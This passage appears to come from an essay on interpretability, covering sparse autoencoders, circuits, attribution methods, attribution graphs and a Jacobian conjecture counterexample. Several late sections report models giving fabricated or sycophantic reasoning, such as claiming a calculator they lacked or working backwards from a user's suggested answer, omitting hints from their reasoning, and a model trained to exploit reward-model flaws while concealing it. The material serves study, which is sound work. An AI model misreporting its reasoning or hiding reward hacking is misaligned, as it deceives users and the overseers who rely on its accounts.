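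The result depends on how freely the researcher may search for the activations that hold S. With a simple mapping, such as a single direction, a high score is hard to get by accident. But Barez and colleagues report that Denis Sutter and others (2025) showed that a sufficiently complex mapping can match an arbitrary network to a chosen algorithm, even a network with random weights. A high score from such a mapping therefore reflects the mapping more than the network.

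Interventions can also miss parts that contribute to an output. If two parts of a network are each sufficient for the output, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the lack of an effect doesn't prove that the part played no role. Yetman thinks this is manageable, because researchers can run a network on the same input as often as they like and remove different combinations of parts. That works when there are a few candidates, but with thousands of units there are too many combinations to test.

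### From decodable to used to causal role

Hu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, try to put such evidence in order. They argue that researchers too easily slide from one claim to a stronger one, and that neuroscientists made the same mistakes earlier. Their advice takes the form of five principles, along with a preliminary warning that every result depends partly on how somebody measured it:

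1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a unit, a direction or a circuit of several parts, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that one can decode from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Find out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and reconsider the first choice if necessary.

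They use "represented" for information that is merely decodable, so their second principle corresponds to the step from Harding's first condition to her second. The third principle goes further than either. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, which suggests that the region produces the song. But after permanent damage to the region, the bird soon recovers, because the sudden silencing had mainly disturbed other regions downstream. Similarly, after researchers remove some attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) from a language model, later parts of the model partly compensate, by different amounts on different inputs.

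Hu and colleagues recommend establishing what a part does by stating its supposed operation in advance and working out what else should follow. If unit A in the toy network indicates fluid, setting it to 1 should trigger the flag on any scan, even a clear one. If A only amplifies another unit's signal, setting it to 1 should do nothing while that unit is at zero. Fixing A at 0.5 could lower accuracy in both cases, so that experiment alone can't distinguish the two.

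The survey by Barez and colleagues shows that the field is still far from meeting such standards routinely. They recommend probes for generating hypotheses and detecting information, but not for claims about what a model uses. Circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Researchers often report selected examples, leave out simple baselines, and say little about whether a result holds under a different random seed. Barez and colleagues propose judging every method by whether it attributes the behaviour to the right parts, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable its results are, whether the parts are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation.

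Some newer methods train a second language model to answer questions in plain English about the first one's activations. The answers are much easier to read than a list of directions, but recent studies in the survey found that the second model may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and infer a plausible answer from it. If the prompt asks for a boastful reply, for example, the second model can answer that the first is about to boast, whether or not the first model uses those activations to do so.

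## Whether there is one correct reading of a network's internals

Two teams could study the same network, attach different labels to its parts, and both find evidence for their labels. The labels may be two ways of describing the same thing, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are for temperature. Or the evidence may not be enough to determine what the parts represent.

### Changing the basis

Take a hidden layer with two units and no rectifier. On each scan, u is the brightness of the left lung and v is the brightness of the right, and the next layer computes

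y = u − v

which is far from zero when only one lung is pale. An engineer now changes the weights so that the first unit computes u′ = u + v, while the second still computes v. She also changes the next layer to

y = u′ − 2v

Since (u + v) − 2v = u − v, every scan gets the same output as before. But the first unit, which used to respond only to the left lung, now responds to both lungs.

The same trick works for any linear layer. If h = W₁x and y = W₂h, the engineer can pick any invertible matrix R, replace W₁ with RW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂R⁻¹. The next layer undoes the change, because W₂R⁻¹RW₁x = W₂W₁x. Infinitely many matrices work, and nearly all of them change what every unit responds to.

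A rectifier between the layers removes most of this freedom. Let 0 stand for average brightness, so that u and v can be negative, and suppose u = 1 and v = −1. The rectifiers turn these into 1 and 0, and the output is 1. If the engineer mixes the units first, the rectifiers receive 0 and −1 and turn both into 0, so the output is 0. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention two changes that still leave the output the same. An engineer can reorder the units, or multiply what enters a rectifier by a positive number and divide what leaves it by the same number. Neither affects which inputs activate a unit. Transformers allow more freedom in some places. Attention scores depend only on the products of queries and keys, so in the basic form of attention an engineer can rotate all of them together without changing any score.

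Someone who looks for meaningful directions instead of meaningful units can still recover the brightness of the left lung, as u′ − v. But even a layer with two units has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to pick out the ones that matter. Sparse autoencoders are one way, and researchers have tested whether they lead to a single answer.

### Different autoencoders, different features

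In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains only features that don't split into simpler ones. To test whether anything was left out, they trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model, and added features from larger ones to smaller ones. If an added feature reduced the reconstruction error, the smaller autoencoder had missed something. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure", but one with 768 features had nothing close to it. The smaller autoencoder's error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's where that feature was active, and 0.48 higher elsewhere. In all, 657 of the larger autoencoder's 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

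Larger autoencoders have the opposite fault of merging separate features into combinations. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder can use six features, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination. A blue square activates two of the six but only one of the nine, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine, although the six are simpler. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of an existing one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the components, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the components accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions,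 so they may not fully describe many of the features.

Besides its size, an autoencoder's random starting weights affect which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close match in the other autoencoder, both in what activates it and in the direction it adds to the reconstruction. For a layer of Pythia, a language model with 160 million weights, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

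Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite well where it would be active. A researcher with only one autoencoder would have had no reason to doubt it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses. Their result doesn't rule out such a list, because training an autoencoder can end in many different solutions, and all of them could miss it. Leask and colleagues also leave open whether canonical units exist.

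### Many circuits and algorithms for one network

The trouble may lie with autoencoders, in which case researchers could avoid it by asking which algorithm a network runs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

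Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed the function perfectly on their own. For each circuit, an average of 536 ways of assigning logical operations to the units agreed with the activations, giving about 45,500 interpretations in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for units that could be carrying out their steps. Both algorithms passed the interchange tests of causal abstraction perfectly, with a combined 159 ways of matching their steps to units.

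Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network might run it in both. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so there is little evidence for choosing between interpretations. When they trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of interpretations fell, at least up to four functions. But it rose with network size, from a median of 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

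*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that any algorithm for a task can pass the interchange tests on any network that solves the task, if the researcher may use any mapping, however complicated, between activations and the algorithm's variables. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs always produce different activations. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some activations that lead to it, and that the network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

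The result holds because the mapping is so flexible. If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough mapping can recover any intermediate value the algorithm would have computed. When the researcher swaps in a value from another run, the mapping can produce activations that make the network give the predicted answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, since a proof that they exist doesn't show that anyone could find them. The models' task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the one that isn't the giver. With a non-linear mapping, Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since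 it assumes a network that solves the task.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The obvious reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear mapping matched the algorithm well only after the model had learned the task. They suspect that this counts in favour of linear mappings but say they can't justify this formally. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Allowing only linear mappings also means missing any information that a network stores non-linearly.

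Testing the mapping on new cases may be better. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear mapping on some names and tested it on others, it failed. This test doesn't assume anything about how a network stores information. It rules out mappings that have merely memorised the examples, but several algorithms could still pass it.

Another approach is to train many autoencoders and keep what they have in common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with different starting weights. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The overlap is larger than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but the model was different, the autoencoders were smaller, and the criterion for a match was less strict. Removing stable features damaged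 both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more of the unstable features to roughly compensate for how rarely those features are active.

The unstable features from different runs also occupied nearly the same region of activation space, although few individual directions matched, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, in which 80 features pointed in many different directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, whereas features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that a shared plane can cause instability, but not that it always does so in real models.

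Hu and colleagues cite this result as a case where a higher-level description is stable while the individual parts vary. Checking for stability also reveals some false readings. In a GPT-2 with random weights, automatically generated descriptions of features can still score well, but hardly any features are stable. A stable feature isn't necessarily a correct one, though. All the autoencoders have the same bias toward sparsity, so they might all learn a single feature for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square". The older type of autoencoder, which uses the penalty λ‖z‖₁, had 81% stable features in one of these comparisons but reconstructed the activations less accurately than the type in the main experiment.

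Another approach is to give up on a single description and ask when two descriptions are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two networks share an interpretation, they alter parts of the first that don't matter for the task and check whether its activations still resemble the original's more than the second network's. They then swap the networks' roles and repeat the test. The score is 0 if the original is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means the test can't tell the networks apart.

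Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 small transformers, built to run six known algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting one averaged 0.01. On the task with the two names, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, while comparisons within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. Earlier studies had also found that the families solve this task differently.

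The test can be run without knowing what the algorithm is. But making the altered networks requires knowing which parts don't matter, and Méloux and colleagues found 85 answers to that in a single tiny network. The test also compares activations by how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other, so it relies on much the same assumption as linear mappings do. The definition wouldn't remove all the rivals either, because two algorithms may both fit one network but aren't equivalent if some other network implements only one of them.

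Méloux and colleagues consider a less strict view, that perhaps nobody needs to choose between two interpretations of a network if both allow people to predict and control it. Physicists similarly have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which assume different basic quantities but make identical predictions. This view is reasonable for an engineer who wants to stop a model from doing something, but it helps less when the interpretations predict different behaviour on untried inputs.

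### Do the parts stand for anything in the world?

Some philosophers doubt that the parts of a network have the kind of meaning these methods look for. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) asks whether networks represent the world as scientific models do. Duede accepts that a network's inputs and outputs stand for things, such as pixels and pneumonia. In a simple regression formula, the parts in between also stand for things. For example, the number that multiplies a patient's age might be the rise in blood pressure per year. At the other extreme, physicists have simulated fluids as particles that hop around a grid in discrete steps. These simulations get the overall flow right, even though the grid corresponds to nothing in a real fluid.

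Duede thinks the evidence supports placing deep networks near the grid model. He objects that people who say layers build complex concepts from simple ones are assuming that the early layers contain concepts. All we know is that each layer transforms the numbers from the previous layer. If every weight helps to represent everything, no single weight or unit has its own content.

By Duede's own definition, one could refute him with a regular and systematic account of what most of a network's parts mean in terms of the world and how their arrangement contributes to that meaning. One good case isn't enough, because he denies only a general warrant for such readings. The Othello-GPT experiments are strong evidence about one aspect of one small model. Sparse autoencoders cover much more of a network, but the features they find depend on the random seed, so they hardly provide a systematic assignment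 of meanings.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) is more willing to find something like concepts inside networks. He takes a concept to be a fairly stable but revisable representation that its owner can combine with others. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat may have the concepts of dog, hunting partner and threat. A functional concept proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. A network might have a proxy for "dog" that lets it sort photographs perfectly but has no connection to legs or fur when a new task depends on them.

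Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language, and engineers use the name for networks that succeed by similar tricks. Boge worries about the reverse, a network that is "actually smart" because it has a proxy for a real pattern that no human has a concept of. His main example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, its predictions were as accurate as experimental measurements in two-thirds of cases, yet biologists may not know which features it relies on. If Boge is right, a unit could have a definite meaning even if every label people propose for it is wrong. Several labels might then fit about equally well because none of them is right.

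Boge posits proxies to explain how well networks perform, so he would have no reason to posit one if a shortcut, such as a technician's letter, explained the performance just as well. His further claim that networks have only proxies would fail if a network kept making the right connections in unfamiliar tasks and adapted old skills to new kinds of problem. He expected it to be easier to defend attributing real concepts to models that combine text with images and other inputs. Such models are now common, so his caution may be partly out of date.

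Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, focuses on the people who use a network. Scientists normally learn from a model by interpreting its parts using what they know about the world, and then reasoning with those parts. With a generic network, they just read off a prediction and believe it. On his view, probes and interventions may show that a network uses some information, but this explains the network and doesn't by itself give people a model they can reason with.

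He makes an exception for architectures that incorporate theory. AlphaFold2, for example, encourages its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, which says that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. This makes it more likely that the network has picked up real structure, and we can see why without interpreting individual weights.

The clearest counterexample to Kieval would be a field in which scientists agree on how to match the parts of an off-the-shelf network to features of the world, and draw sound conclusions from that match. High accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because Kieval grants that a generic network can predict well.

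## Explaining why a network gave a particular output

Researchers can look for the causes of a single output without first deciding what the network's internal parts represent, since they can change the input and see what happens to the output. But different changes to the input can point to different causes, even for a very simple network.

### One flag, five methods

Suppose that a network flags a scan for pneumonia if the lower lung looks pale or the technician's letter is on the film, and that a man's scan has both. Let x₁ be 1 if the lung is pale and x₂ be 1 if the letter is there, and let each be 0 otherwise. The network computes

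y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which is 1 (a flag) if either input is 1, and 0 if neither is. Engineers have several standard ways to explain the man's score of 1:

- Removal sets one input to 0 and records the drop in the output. The drop is 0 for the paleness and 0 for the letter, because either is enough without the other.
- Saliency is the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ, which measures how fast the output f changes when input j changes slightly. For an image, this gives one number per pixel, which engineers draw as a map. Here both slopes are 0, because the two rectifiers rise equally fast and cancel out.
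- Integrated gradients average the slope along a straight line from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the actual input: (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα. From a baseline of (0, 0), the slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so each input gets ½.
- SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each input the average of what it adds. Whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½.
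- A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that reverses the decision, or in symbols the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). Here one has to take away both the paleness and the letter.

These results are compatible because each method uses a different contrast. Removal compares the scan with the same scan without the letter, and saliency compares it with almost identical scans. Integrated gradients and SHAP divide up the difference between the scan and a baseline. The counterfactual compares the scan with the nearest one that the network wouldn't flag. To test whether the letter can trigger a flag by itself, an engineer would need to compare a normal scan with the letter to a normal scan without it.

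The scores also depend on the baseline. SHAP usually fills in missing inputs from real data instead of setting them to 0. If half of the hospital's scans are pale and half have the letter, independently of each other, the average output is 0.75. Each input then gets only ⅛, because the two scores split the difference between the man's output of 1 and that average.

Scores of ½ and ½ also give little information about how the inputs work together. With a baseline of (0, 0), SHAP gives the same scores for a network that flags a scan only if both the paleness and the letter are present, and for one that averages the two inputs. Yet erasing the letter would cancel the first network's flag, halve the second's output, and change nothing in the "or" network. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features,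 and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that it can be misleading to judge saliency maps by whether they highlight what a person would look at, as people often did. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are gone.

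Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed when layers were randomized. But guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the rectifiers, gave much the same maps however many layers were random. With integrated gradients, a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. The method multiplies each average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map tends to resemble the input image whatever the slopes are.

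In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they fitted more than 95% of the training examples. Such a network has memorised its examples without learning what a digit looks like, but some methods still produced sensible-looking highlights of the digit. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained network. On an X-ray, such a map could neatly trace the ribs and the border of the lung no matter which network it was meant to explain.

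These tests can rule a method out, but passing them shows only that a map depends on the weights and the training labels. The map could still highlight the wrong pixels.

### What a score can't predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

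An input can get a positive score even when increasing it slightly would lower the output. For example, a model might have a single input with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so a complete method has to give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −2, so increasing the input slightly would raise f and lower g.

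The theorem extends this to any class of models whose outputs can vary freely away from the input in question, which includes neural networks of reasonable size. Suppose somebody uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to small changes in one input. Whatever rule they use, its worst-case rates of correctly identifying each hypothesis add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

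A worst case may never come up in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether one could tell from the scores if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance on both questions. Simpler methods such as plain gradients could do better on tables of data, but on images every method was at about chance. People do draw such conclusions from these scores. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

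The theorem shows that the scores are a poor guide to what small changes would do. It doesn't show that they are wrong about the difference from the baseline. To find out what small changes would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making them and running the model many times. For example, the hospital can erase the letter from several hundred scans and count how many flags disappear.

A more recent test found a similar weakness in SHAP scores for features inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the scores of 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of raising or lowering each feature. The scores predicted the size of the effects moderately well, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 for two types of classifier, but they didn't reliably predict the direction. The weights of the simpler, linear classifier predicted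 the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

### Several measures of faithfulness

A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the output. Researchers measure faithfulness in many ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures apply to explanations that pick out a set of inputs. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when the network gets only those inputs, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the network gets only the other inputs, and a large drop is good.

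Suppose someone explains the man's flag by the paleness alone. With only the paleness, the "or" network still outputs 1, so the drop is 0 and the explanation is perfectly sufficient. With the paleness removed and only the letter left, the output is also 1. The drop is again 0, but for comprehensiveness that is the worst possible score for this network.

The third measure, infidelity, applies to scores. We remove various inputs, compare the actual change in output with the change predicted from the scores, and average the squared errors. If we remove only one input at a time, scores of 0 and 0 have no error, while ½ and ½ have an average squared error of ¼. But if we remove the paleness, the letter and both together equally often, the average is ⅓ for 0 and 0, and only ⅙ for ½ and ½. Which scores have the lower infidelity therefore depends on which removals we test.

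Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until one specifies what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine them, and defends these choices for the use at hand. This seems right for the "or" network, where every number is correct and the only disagreement is about which numbers matter. But a map that stays the same when the weights are random would fail under any reasonable set of choices.

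Some measures are themselves flawed. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods pass this test trivially, because their scores add up by design. Removing part of an image, for example by covering it with a grey patch, creates a picture unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the patch rather than to the missing content. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results depend on the size of the patches and on what replaces them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires that a faithful method's scores predict the effects of interventions and that the model has met such interventions in training, for example by learning from texts with some words masked.

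Newer architectures have made explanation harder. *HiLRP* (2026) compares 14 methods on 10 architectures and reports that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformers. It also reports that one popular measure of faithfulness was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be computed. The paper proposes a rival method, so its comparison may be biased against the older ones.

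### Tracing one prompt through a language model

All these methods connect inputs with outputs and leave out the steps in between, which can matter. This second network also flags a scan if it is pale or has the letter:

y = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If both inputs are 1, the hidden unit computes max(0, 0) = 0, so the whole output comes from the paleness. In the first network, the paleness and the letter contribute equally. Similarly, if two people throw rocks at a window and both rocks hit at once, both people broke it, but if one rock arrives first, only the person who threw it did. Removal, SHAP and counterfactuals can't distinguish the two networks, because both give the same output for every combination of 0s and 1s, so one has to examine their internal computations to tell them apart.

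Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to do this for language models. They start from the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates parts of a transformer with sparse features. For one particular prompt, they add correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and hold the attention shares fixed at the values they had in the original model. The substitute model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It is also simple enough that each feature's total input is a sum of separate contributions, one from each earlier feature. A contribution is

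A = a × w

where a is the earlier feature's activation and w is the weight of the connection. An attribution graph shows the features as dots and the contributions as arrows, from the words of the prompt to the next token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important ones. Typically this leaves a tenth of the dots and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

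Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin", and there is also a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. The first result explains why the model said "Austin" rather than another state capital, and the second explains why it named a capital at all. Replacing the Texas features with those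 for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

Researchers also described to the model a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. Features for that diagnosis had also been active.

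These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The correction terms have no interpretation. Because the attention shares are fixed, a graph shows which information moved between words but not why it moved. A graph also can't show why a feature stayed inactive, which is a serious gap for anyone asking why a model didn't refuse a dangerous request.

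Later work has addressed some of this. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain the attention shares by pairs of features and add these explanations to the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers the OpenMOSS group's graphs of the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, and these also break attention into simpler parts. Other groups have reproduced the basic method. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a substitute with 59% token accuracy, similar to what Ameisen and colleagues found before adding correction terms.

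### When a model explains itself

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it wrote that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph showed a different method. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process, so its explanation needn't match its method.

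Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can help cause the answer, because the model reads its own earlier words as it continues. But this reasoning can also be misleading. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. In a third case, the user asked for five times that cosine and suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written reasoning to reach the new one.

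A model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models came out in early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

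Leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, and some of the steps may have influenced the answer. But the hint explains why the model gave this answer rather than the one it gave without a hint. If a language model read the man's X-ray and didn't mention the technician's letter, that would be weak evidence that the letter hadn't affected its answer. Erasing the letter from the image and running the model again would be a better test.

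### Explanations in terms of reasons

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recommends studying a network as biologists study an organism, by identifying its working parts, finding out what each does and showing how they produce a decision together. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people who want to assess a decision often don't need this much detail. For example, we can understand why a town council banned tall buildings without scanning its members' brains. It is enough to know that most of them wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban would do so. Zerilli thinks that machines which take over decisions from people should meet the same standard, unless there is a special reason to ask for more.

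Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One can take this stance towards a chess program without supposing that it literally believes anything. In his view, such an explanation is often good enough if it is short enough to understand and reliably predicts what the system will do with other inputs. His best example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" doesn't describe the computation, but it lets people predict the network's mistakes and gives them enough reason to reject its decision.

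The usual objection, which Zerilli attributes to Cynthia Rudin and David Leslie, is that such explanations may not be true of the network, because they come from a simplified model of it that can give similar outputs for different reasons. Zerilli replies that explanations of human decisions are idealised too, and that predictive success shows whether the stated factors were really at work. Zednik similarly holds that physical, mathematical and reason-based explanations of one system can all be legitimate.

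Zerilli's reply works only if the predictions cover cases where one possible cause is present without the others. If nearly every pale scan also has the letter, "because the lung is pale" and "because of the letter" predict the same flags, even if only one is true. Zerilli discusses a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. An explanation that cites race could predict the scores well, although race is not one of the program's inputs. He calls this explanation misleading "in some measure" but still valuable, because it reveals a real correlation. It may well be valuable to someone investigating discrimination, but it is false as an account of what caused a particular score.

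Zerilli accepts that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary, for example when a simpler one predicts badly, when engineers need to repair a fault, or when a network relies on a correlation that nobody understands. He also assumes that the networks he discusses, such as those that assign risk scores, are too simple to have hidden motives. This assumption is less safe for language models. Lindsey and colleagues studied one that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score its answers, and not to reveal that it did so. One supposed flaw was that the programs gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features related to these flaws, the chance that the model would add such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. However, they already knew what kind of motive to look for, unlike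 someone auditing an ordinary model.

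## When a decision is justified

In *Deep Learning*, Buckner distinguishes explaining a network's output from justifying it. If the two are separate, people should be able to justify some outputs without being able to explain them, and vice versa.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the famous Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he announced it in a very casual post on X and had found the counterexample with the language model Fable 5.

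The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. For example, G(x, y) = (x, y + x²) sends (2, 1) to (2, 5), and the polynomial map (x, y − x²) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant of a map comes from the table of its partial derivatives, and measures how much the map stretches small regions around each point. For G it is

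1 × 1 − 0 × 2x = 1

wherever one looks. According to the conjecture, whenever this determinant is a constant other than zero, some polynomial map undoes the original.

The counterexample takes three numbers. With u = 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to

(u³z + y²u(3u + 1), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The check has two steps. The first is to differentiate each of the three expressions with respect to x, y and z, and compute the determinant of the resulting 3 × 3 matrix. The determinant is −2 for all x, y and z. This is easy to see when x and y are both 0, because the rows of the matrix are then (0, 0, 1), (3z, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). The general case only requires more algebra.

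The second step is to check that the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for instance, u is −1/2, so the first expression is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. A map that sends three points to the same place has no inverse, so the conjecture is false.

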